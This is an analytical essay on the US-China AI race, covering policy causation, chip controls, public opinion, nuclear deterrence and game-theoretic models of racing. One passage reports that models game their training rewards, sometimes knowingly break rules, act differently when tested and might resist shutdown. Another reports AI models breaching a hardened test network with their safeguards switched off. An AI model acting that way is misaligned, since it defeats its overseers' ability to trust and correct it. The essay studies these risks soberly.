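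Liu and Widder argue that claims about the race and spending on it reinforce each other. Officials cite the race to justify budgets, restrictions and new institutions. People then point to these as proof of a race, which justifies more of the same. For example, US export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip, a Chinese company did well with it, and American officials took that success as a reason for stricter controls. Liu and Widder call this process "discursive-material articulation".

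The response to R1's efficiency is better evidence of what drives policy. Before January 2025, investors and officials had assumed that better AI needed ever more compute, and had planned data centres and power supplies accordingly. R1 performed competitively with a small fraction of the compute they had thought necessary. American officials said that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to expand energy supply and build data centres faster, although R1's efficiency might have weakened the case for building. The Chinese government did not give up on scale either.

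If R1 had needed enormous amounts of compute, officials would surely have called that a reason to build too. When people draw the same policy from opposite facts, the facts about the rival probably didn't lead them to it. A more charitable reading is that cheaper AI attracts more users and so can increase total demand for compute. Liu and Widder's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because it covers what officials said in public, not what they would have done if R1 had never appeared.

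According to the paper's subtitle, technology enthusiasts in both countries know the race is "unhinged". Users of Reddit and Zhihu spent much of their time on share prices and software while their governments talked about national standing, though these users are not typical citizens.

### The order of May and June 2026

A decision in the spring of 2026 came close to testing whether the race framing drives policy. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. In response, the Trump administration drafted an executive order, most of which was about strengthening the government's own computer systems. The disputed part invited developers to let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 90 days before public release, so that officials could find and fix vulnerabilities first. Participation was voluntary, and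 the draft expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

Agencies spent weeks negotiating the wording of the executive order. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated their support. Companies also pushed to cut the order's 90-day period to 14 days, according to press accounts collected in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). On 20 May the White House invited company leaders to a signing the next afternoon. It canceled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

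Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had telephoned Trump that morning. Officials had believed that Sacks supported the order, but he reportedly told the president that voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Trump then told reporters that he had postponed the order because "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and he didn't want to get in the way of that.

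The administration had settled on a policy, but within hours of somebody raising the race with the president, he dropped it and gave the race as his reason. This appears to be strong evidence for the causal claim, but other things that happened in the same phone call and the same morning may also have influenced him. Sacks also argued that a later administration could make the review compulsory, an objection that would apply even if China had no AI industry. Earlier that month he had said on a podcast that government approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since companies were already keeping such models from the public.

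Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the order was delayed mainly because Trump "just hates regulation". Some in the industry also questioned why the Treasury should have a leading role in fixing software flaws. Reports differ on who lobbied the president. The Washington Post named Elon Musk and Zuckerberg as well as Sacks, but Musk denied it and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the decision.

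Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then worked with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director to revive the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several large AI companies told the administration that their models were only getting more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Trump approved a revised version on the evening of 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone. He signed it the next day, less than two weeks after the postponement (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

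The main change from the draft was to cut the government's early access to models from 90 days to 30. WIRED's sources described few other substantive changes, and the draft already included the ban on licensing. The cut may be smaller than it looks. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the government access for up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Those partners get the model before the public does, so the government may see it more than 30 days before general release.

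China's position in AI hardly changed in those 12 days, but senior aides pressed for the order, and Trump came to believe that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window. At most, the race framing helped delay the order by 12 days and shorten the review. American companies had their own reason to want a short review. As Frazier and Rozenshtein point out, a company that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't, and its closest competitors are mostly other American companies.

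The framing also did not rule out talking to Beijing. A person familiar with the matter told WIRED that the signing freed Bessent to explore a similar arrangement with China, an effort that had been on hold while the administration settled its policy at home.

### Opposite chip policies

Chip policy is a harder test of the claim that the race framing determines which policies governments choose. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Some of its officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. If they were right, the way to win was to deny China the chips.

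The Trump administration kept the race framing but changed the policy. Some of its advisers doubted that AGI was close, including Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", the chips, software and models that customers buy together. By that definition, denying chips to China looks like a mistake because it encourages Chinese companies to build their own. Nvidia made the same argument. The White House order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which accompanied the Action Plan, justified exports as a way to preserve American leadership and reduce the world's dependence on adversaries' technology. By October, Phenomenal World (2025) was reporting that the old consensus of putting national security ahead of selling key technology to rivals was breaking down.

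Two administrations agreed that the United States was in a race with China and had to win, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether to sell China chips. The difference came from their views of AGI and the companies they listened to. The race framing seems to justify policies more than it determines them, since it gave each administration a respectable reason for what it preferred on other grounds.

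Although the race framing is compatible with both restricting and selling chips, it can still keep policymakers from considering other options, such as a slower pace that both countries agree to. When the Action Plan appeared, Chinese and foreign experts were meeting at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the framing's largest effect could be to stop people from making some proposals at all.

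### Profit or fear?

If the framing mostly serves policies that people already want, commercial interest is the obvious candidate to explain why they want them. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and security goals a critical asset for American AI firms, because it brings them government patronage. Companies' positions on chip exports fit this explanation well. Nvidia sells chips and wants to export them, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips, wants tighter export controls. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI. Soon afterwards he started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres.

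But profit doesn't explain the original chip controls, which cost American chipmakers sales. Several officials who developed them had backgrounds in security policy, and one, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. Their fear of what China might do with advanced AI was probably sincere. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a review of the academic and policy literature, attributes the related "cold war" framing largely to security concerns. Officials and commentators regard AI as vital to national security because it has both civilian and military uses.

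Sincere fear could also explain the policies attributed to the race framing, though this explanation is less comfortable for the framing's critics. An official who believes that China could use AI to gain a military advantage would want to respond whether or not anybody called it a race. In practice, fear and self-interest mix. Aschenbrenner may well believe every word of his essay, and readers can't infer from his fund that he doesn't. Self-interest probably explains opposition to safety rules better than fear does, since companies in many industries resist regulation without any foreign rival to point to. Fear better explains the chip controls of 2022.

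### The missile gap

In one well-documented case, a mistaken belief about a rival affected spending. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that it would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead, and by September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. By then Kennedy had asked Congress to fund more missile submarines and double the production capacity for Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

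In a 1967 speech Robert McNamara, the defence secretary throughout this period, said that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. The AI debate lacks comparable testimony from a decision-maker about what the government would otherwise have done. But the mistaken numbers were only part of the cause. In February 1961, several weeks before Kennedy asked for the extra missiles, McNamara had told reporters that he saw no sign of a gap. The government was also guarding against what the Soviet Union might build later, and the armed forces had wanted more missiles anyway.

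People who wanted government money have claimed similar gaps in AI. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House armed services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If Wang meant military spending, his claim conflicts with available estimates, which put the Pentagon ahead. Scale won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. The Pentagon's AI budget request, which covers a narrower category than those estimates, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but this doesn't show that the claims caused the increase.

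An AI gap would be harder to disprove than the missile gap was. Satellite photographs could show how many launchers the Soviet Union had, but people who warn about an AI gap often say that the United States is ahead and could lose its lead, which photographs cannot refute.

### Public opinion

US models are months ahead of Chinese models on most measures, but many Americans believe China is ahead. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed US adults from 22 to 28 June and asked whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. Many said they were not sure, but among those who chose a country, three times as many named China as the United States.

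Pollsters who have asked American voters to choose between caution and speed in AI development have mostly found a preference for caution. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News survey of registered voters from December 2025 in which 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to developing AI, to manage potential risks to the country, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording favours the first answer, since few people oppose being careful. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026, that stated the trade-off more bluntly. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question said it could mean giving up the American lead to China.

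Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans think it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, yet they still prefer to keep rules for safety and security even if development slows. Gallup did not ask which rules they had in mind.

Advocacy groups report larger majorities. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. In May the Future of Life Institute reported that 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. Both groups favour regulation, so their figures may overstate support, but the Fox News and Gallup results point the same way.

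An older poll comes closer to measuring the effect of the framing itself. The conservative America's New Majority Project asked voters about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then asked again. Support for policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent. The poll had no comparison group, so some of the rise may reflect people noticing what the pollster seemed to want. Half of the voters still preferred limits on AI development after hearing about China. Since most voters don't favor the fastest possible development even after considering the threat from China, if the framing does change US policy, it probably does so mainly by persuading officials or giving them an excuse.

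## What would a state gain by leading?

A state with the best AI would gain an advantage in cyber operations and probably in conventional war, though its rival might catch up within months. Some people expect it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. The case for racing rests mostly on this possibility, and nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that any state could gain such a lead.

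### The argument for racing

The argument has four premises:

1. AI will soon speed up its own development.
2. A small lead will then become a large one.
3. A large lead will give a decisive strategic advantage.
4. A rival's victory would be very bad.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for leading in June 2024, in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" of *Situational Awareness*. He wanted American AI companies to guard their secrets far more closely, work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and build their data centres at home. These steps were meant to give the United States and its allies a lead of about two years. They could use part of that lead for safety, for instance by pausing AI development for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Once China could see that it would lose, the allies would offer it a deal. They would leave its internal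 affairs alone and share AI's peaceful benefits, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of new weapons.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, expand its AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also share AI's benefits with any country that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing.

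Amodei has since added the condition that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He still considers a Chinese lead a grave danger.

Even if each premise is likely, all of them together may not be. If each of the first three has a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. These numbers are only an illustration. A one-in-three chance that another country will dominate the world would still justify a great deal of effort, but it would justify less risk-taking than near certainty would.

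### AI that speeds up AI research

AI already does much of the work of building AI. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI did 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its models. By June, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Programming is only part of research, though. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

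The resulting speedup in research is harder to estimate. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That is only 1.35 times as fast if AI does 26 percent of the work, but 10 times as fast if it does 90 percent. The formula is crude because it ignores AI's help with the remaining work, but it shows why the last few tasks that AI can't speed up matter so much.

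Experiments are likely to be among those tasks. Researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and a large training run occupies many chips for weeks, however quickly someone thought of the idea. Both leading advocates of the race argument acknowledge that compute is important. Aschenbrenner credits better algorithms with at least half of AI progress, which leaves up to half for more compute. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI.

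AI researchers could get around part of this limit by doing more with each chip. Aschenbrenner thought the West's advantage in algorithms might soon be worth a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times as large. So AI is already speeding up its own development, as the first premise requires, but runaway acceleration is much less certain. A shortage of chips would slow both countries, but China more than the United States.

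### How long a lead would last

A lead of the same number of months can matter much more when progress speeds up. If research capability doubles every 12 months, a country three months behind has about 84 percent of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the same delay leaves the country with 12.5 percent. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive during a fast intelligence explosion. But the follower still reaches each level three months later, so the lead is decisive only if the leader uses those months to do something the follower can't undo.

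Theft and copying could shorten the delay. Aschenbrenner himself warned that without much better security, American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. Some critics replied that stolen secrets are of little use without the practical know-how to train large models. He answered that Chinese engineers already had that know-how, and that someone could explain the missing algorithms in an hour-long call. Stealing a finished model's weights would be worse, because the thief could immediately use the model for AI research.

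Aschenbrenner's 24 months ended in June 2026, with the best Chinese models still only months behind. Leaked secrets could explain the small gap, but so could distillation and good Chinese research. Dubach's review of his forecasts, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, Aschenbrenner expected Washington to treat AI as a matter of national security, but it loosened export controls.

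China might even prefer to come second. Karl Mueller suggests this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of papers. Beijing could let American companies reach AGI first, take what it can through espionage, and expect to put the technology to better use.

Past gaps may be a poor guide to future ones if the best models start to improve faster. AISI warned that the shrinking lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity could not be used to predict whether they would match the recent jumps by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For now, the American lead is much closer to two months than to two years, and Aschenbrenner thought a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety.

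### Nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence packed a century of military progress into a decade, a country could build up such a lead in two or three years.

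But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the RAND collection, argues that AGI would not let its owner conquer a country that has them. Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear state can destroy them even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

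Fearon compares wars between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. AI could make a country much better at fighting, but a weaker nuclear power that cares more about the outcome could still prevail by accepting more risk.

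To escape this situation, the leader in AI would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to hit submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of pieces of hardware would have to work, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. If the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each, it would destroy all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Even at 99 percent, at least one would survive about one time in ten, and a single submarine could destroy several cities.

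Missile defence faces similar difficulties. The rival can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. Instead of using missiles, it can also smuggle bombs into the leader's country in advance or send them towards its ports in underwater drones. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure that nuclear arsenals would survive, but think they might be hard to disable because they are so simple. The first nuclear bombs contained no computers, and today's weapons are not networked, so an AI system could not hack them directly. Submarines can hide hundreds of feet down in a vast ocean, and churning seawater limits how much useful engine noise gets through. Goldstein and Salib concede that an AI system might attack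 the equipment that transmits launch orders.

Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines. He also imagines swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Amodei adds cyberattacks on launch-detection satellites and influence operations against the people who run nuclear systems. He also suggests that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without giving it a clear moment to retaliate. He accepts that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

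A breakthrough in sensors could expose all ten submarines at once, which weakens the calculation above. But the leader still could not test the attack as a whole, and the rival would have time to respond while the leader built and deployed the new sensors. For example, Fearon relays a suggestion that Russia could move missile submarines into Lake Baikal, where forces that hunt them at sea could not reach them.

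Fearon's argument is more convincing about whether the leader would dare to attack than about whether the rival would feel safe. A government that feared for its nuclear forces might sabotage the leader's AI programme. Goldstein and Salib worry that it might also let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically. Wider launch authority or an automatic system would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, even if the leader never had a usable first strike.

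If deterrence holds, a lead would still matter in wars that don't threaten a nuclear power's survival. Goldstein and Salib think that if America lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its power to intervene elsewhere, for example against Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon's example is an attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting could help China disable American forces early. These losses would be serious, especially for the Taiwanese, but much less serious than China ruling the world.

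### Cyber operations

A lead in AI already has some measurable value in cyber operations. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on OpenAI models' attempts to break into a simulated company network, the hardest the institute had built. AISI had strengthened the network's security and planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network had taken five months to build, and the head of AISI said the institute had expected it to hold for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

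The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, lists the limits that AISI reported:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack.
- It was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks.
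- The models had only one narrow goal, and a setup error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended.

A military network with an alert staff could be much harder to break into. But AISI noted that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the model's results.

The test gives some support to the race argument. OpenAI's models went from failing every time to succeeding every time, so a gap that looks small on a general index could decide whether a particular operation works. The test is weaker evidence for lasting dominance, because a rival with a comparable model a few months later could carry out similar attacks. Meanwhile, defenders could use the best models to find and fix their own weaknesses.

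Fearon also points out that disabling a rival's command systems would probably bring only a temporary gain, so the attacker would need physical force to make it permanent. If both countries suspected intruders in their own networks, neither could be sure its forces would work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war. The main exception would be a country that could clear its own networks while disabling its rival's. Fearon doesn't know whether that is realistic, but thinks it could greatly help conventional operations in the short run.

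### If the rival won

Aschenbrenner most fears a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. Human soldiers and police can refuse orders or join a coup, but robotic ones could obey their leader perfectly while AI systems searched the whole population for dissent. He cites China's detention of a million Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong and its threats against Taiwan as reasons not to trust the Communist Party with such power. He also says he doesn't know the party's intentions.

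Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worries about, but he also lists democracies and AI companies. A government normally needs many people to carry out repression, and some of them may refuse. AI would let any government, including a democratic one, do it with fewer people, so an American victory would not by itself remove the danger.

Most people who value democracy will accept that Chinese dominance would be very bad, but the harm from a Chinese lead in AI depends on how much power the lead would bring. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why Americans should expect to keep control of an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist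 Max Tegmark calls the coalition plan fundamentally flawed and contrary to American national security interests.

### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that national power has come more from adopting a technology widely than from inventing it first. In the industrial revolutions he examines, widespread adoption took decades and depended on factors such as engineering schools and common technical standards.

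In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other advanced chemicals. The United States was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to another, and at training ordinary engineers to use them. The United States, not Germany, overtook Britain as the leading economic power. If AI follows this pattern, a three-month lead in models matters much less than getting factories, hospitals and armed forces to use AI well.

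AGI may break the pattern because, unlike machine tools, it might be able to train engineers and redesign the factories that use it. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, followed by robot factories that build more robots. If he is right, diffusion could take years instead of decades, and the country that built AGI first could be well ahead in using it too.

Fearon doubts that greater intelligence would remove most of the delays, because putting a new weapon into service takes thousands of decisions by people who disagree and don't share everything they know. He suspects the largest military gains will go to the country that best reorganises its defence industry, and success at that depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI. Amodei similarly concedes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that he is less confident that AI can produce economic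 growth in poor countries than that it can invent new technologies, because people constrain an economy more than they do invention.

Programmers have adopted AI rapidly, but software companies can use AI-written code almost immediately, without building a factory or retraining an army. Manufacturers and militaries may take longer to adopt AI.

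## Does racing make advanced AI more dangerous?

Racing probably makes advanced AI more dangerous, because it leaves developers less time for safety work and gives governments more reason to fear an attack or to launch one. Nobody can say how much more dangerous. Researchers who model the race mathematically disagree about whether two governments that understood the risks would race anyway. Much of the disagreement is over how bad each government thinks losing would be.

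### Three dangers

Rendall and colleagues warn that a country racing to superintelligence could be overtaken by its rival, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. Arms races have long carried the first two dangers, but losing control of the technology itself is a new one.

At most one country can win a race, and it might not be the one that started it. Starting a race can also create a competitor. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence now, but think it may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

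A race could lead to war partly by encouraging armed forces to automate their decisions. Faster weapons leave commanders less time to think. If an attack could disable a country's forces within minutes, the country might lose its chance to respond while waiting for a person's approval, so each side is tempted to let machines decide more. Rendall and colleagues fear that this could extend to launching nuclear weapons, especially in a weaker state that is losing ground. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch. Several governments have said they will keep people involved in nuclear decisions, but some nuclear powers may not do so.

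Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might decide more rationally than frightened people. But adversaries can trick AI systems, which can also miss things that people grasp intuitively. Officials who forget these limits may rely on AI too heavily in a crisis. Hidden cyberattacks add to the danger, because a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

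A government might also attack because it expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage. It would need only to believe this, whether or not a lead in AI really brings dominance. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions, and that each undermines the case for racing:

- Its rivals have not grasped what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing, and there is nobody to beat.
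- It can hide how far it has got. This is unlikely, because rivals can watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals expect to win. But then the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Better protection against spies would not solve the problem. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival that could no longer keep pace by stealing the research would have more reason to bomb the data centres.

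Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a war over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Strikes or cyberattacks might not end a rival's programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and both countries already worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A deliberate war to stop an AI programme therefore seems less likely than a crisis over Taiwan that escalates because each side fears falling behind.

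Loss of control is a danger even without a race, because developers don't know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. They train models partly by rewarding good results, and models often find unintended ways to earn the reward, sometimes by knowingly breaking rules. Many models can also tell when they are being tested and may behave differently, so good test results are less reassuring. A superintelligent system could be dangerous without being hostile. It could have reason to take resources and resist being switched off, because both would help it achieve most goals. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

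Racing makes loss of control more likely because it takes time and money away from safety research. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on safety. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Officials who thought defeat unbearable might accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control of AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

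The best evidence that competition weakens safety comes from companies. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, reviews it in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. By 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage concedes that testing had become more efficient, but doubts that this explains the whole change. But these companies compete mostly with one another, so the evidence shows more about commercial competition than about rivalry with China.

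### A worked example

A simple game with invented numbers shows why governments might race despite these dangers. Two states are developing advanced AI, and each chooses to be careful or fast. The chance of a disaster is 5 percent if both are careful, 20 percent if one is fast and 25 percent if both are fast. If there is no disaster, one state wins and the other loses. Two states that make the same choice each win half the time, but a fast state beats a careful one 90 percent of the time. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth *L*, and a disaster is worth 0 to both.

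Suppose that *L* is 20. A fast state with a careful rival avoids disaster 80 percent of the time. It then has a 90 percent chance of getting 100 and a 10 percent chance of getting 20. Its average payoff is 0.8 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20), or 73.6. The same method gives the other payoffs:

| A state's position | *L* = 20 | *L* = 75 | *L* = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a careful rival | 57 | 83.1 | 90.3 |
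| Fast, with a careful rival | 73.6 | 78 | 79.2 |
| Careful, with a fast rival | 22.4 | 62 | 72.8 |
| Fast, with a fast rival | 45 | 65.6 | 71.3 |

When losing is worth 20, a state does better by being fast whatever its rival does. Being fast gets it 73.6 instead of 57 if the rival is careful, and 45 instead of 22.4 if the rival is fast. So both states are fast and get 45 each, though they would have got 57 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two individually sensible choices together raise the chance of disaster from 5 to 25 percent.

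When losing is worth 75, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to be careful, it does better by being careful too (83.1 versus 78). If it expects the rival to be fast, it does better by being fast (65.6 versus 62). In this trust dilemma, both states prefer mutual care and neither would gain by abandoning it, but they may still race if they don't trust each other.

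When losing is worth 90, a government does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. If it raced anyway, it would be acting against its own interest. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people dismiss this possibility too quickly. The companies say they are racing and act accordingly, but that doesn't prove that speed is in their interest.

Only the value of losing, *L*, changes from one column to the next; the chances of disaster and of winning stay the same. In this example, being careful is the best response to a careful rival when *L* is above about 62, and to a fast rival when *L* is above about 85.

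The race framing lowers *L* by making losing look worse. A government that expects to share in AI's benefits even if it comes second might put *L* at 75. If its advisers persuade it that the winner takes everything, it might put *L* at 20, and it would then be fast even if it trusted its rival completely. The advisers could be right, but if they are wrong, their advice will have created a prisoner's dilemma.

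A government's estimate of the danger can also change the game. With *L* at 20, its estimate of the chance of disaster when one state is fast would have to nearly double, from 20 percent to more than 38 percent, before its best response to a careful rival was to be careful too.

### When danger can restrain both sides

Several published models have a similar structure. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first country to reach AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance *x*, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for accidents, misuse and conflict. The game is a prisoner's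 dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.1, the gain is 0.4 × 80, or 32, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma unless the shared cost is at least 32. If *B* is 60, the gain falls to 16, and a shared cost of 16 is enough to make restraint stable. When the shared cost exceeds the gain, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Accelerating is still the best response to a rival that accelerates, because both countries bear the whole shared cost once either one accelerates.

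*B* includes whatever the second country gains by adopting AGI after the first has built it. A government that cares most about getting AI into factories and hospitals may therefore think *B* is close to *A* and have little reason to accelerate. Beijing's plans suggest it may see the race this way. If Washington doesn't, the two governments value coming second differently, a possibility Abraham and colleagues leave for future work.

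They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries benefit from ordinary AI until it does. Restraint is easier when careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is probably far off. Suppose accelerating alone brings a gain of 32 and a shared loss of 10, for a net gain of 22. If AGI has a 1 in 10 chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to yield only about 2.4 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 1 in 2, it has to yield 22 more. Two countries that hope to restrain each other would find it easier to start while AGI still seems distant.

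An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), reaches a more hopeful conclusion by comparing building superintelligence with not building it at all. If neither country builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. If a country builds it, there is a probability *q* of losing control, which costs everyone *D*. Otherwise the winner gains *W* and the loser loses the same amount. Building alone then pays (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is less than 0 when

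*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

Above this threshold, neither country wants to build if it trusts the other not to. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 percent. It reaches 50 percent only if disaster is no worse than victory is good. The essay responds to a claim that an agreement could work only if the chance of disaster were "well north of 50%". Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put that chance at 10 percent or more.

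This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, although that decided the worked example above. If both countries stop, neither can lose to the other, whereas if both continue carefully, one still develops advanced AI first. Fear of losing is therefore more of an obstacle to careful development than to a complete halt, provided that each side trusts the other to stop. A temporary halt would be different, because one country could still win after it ended.

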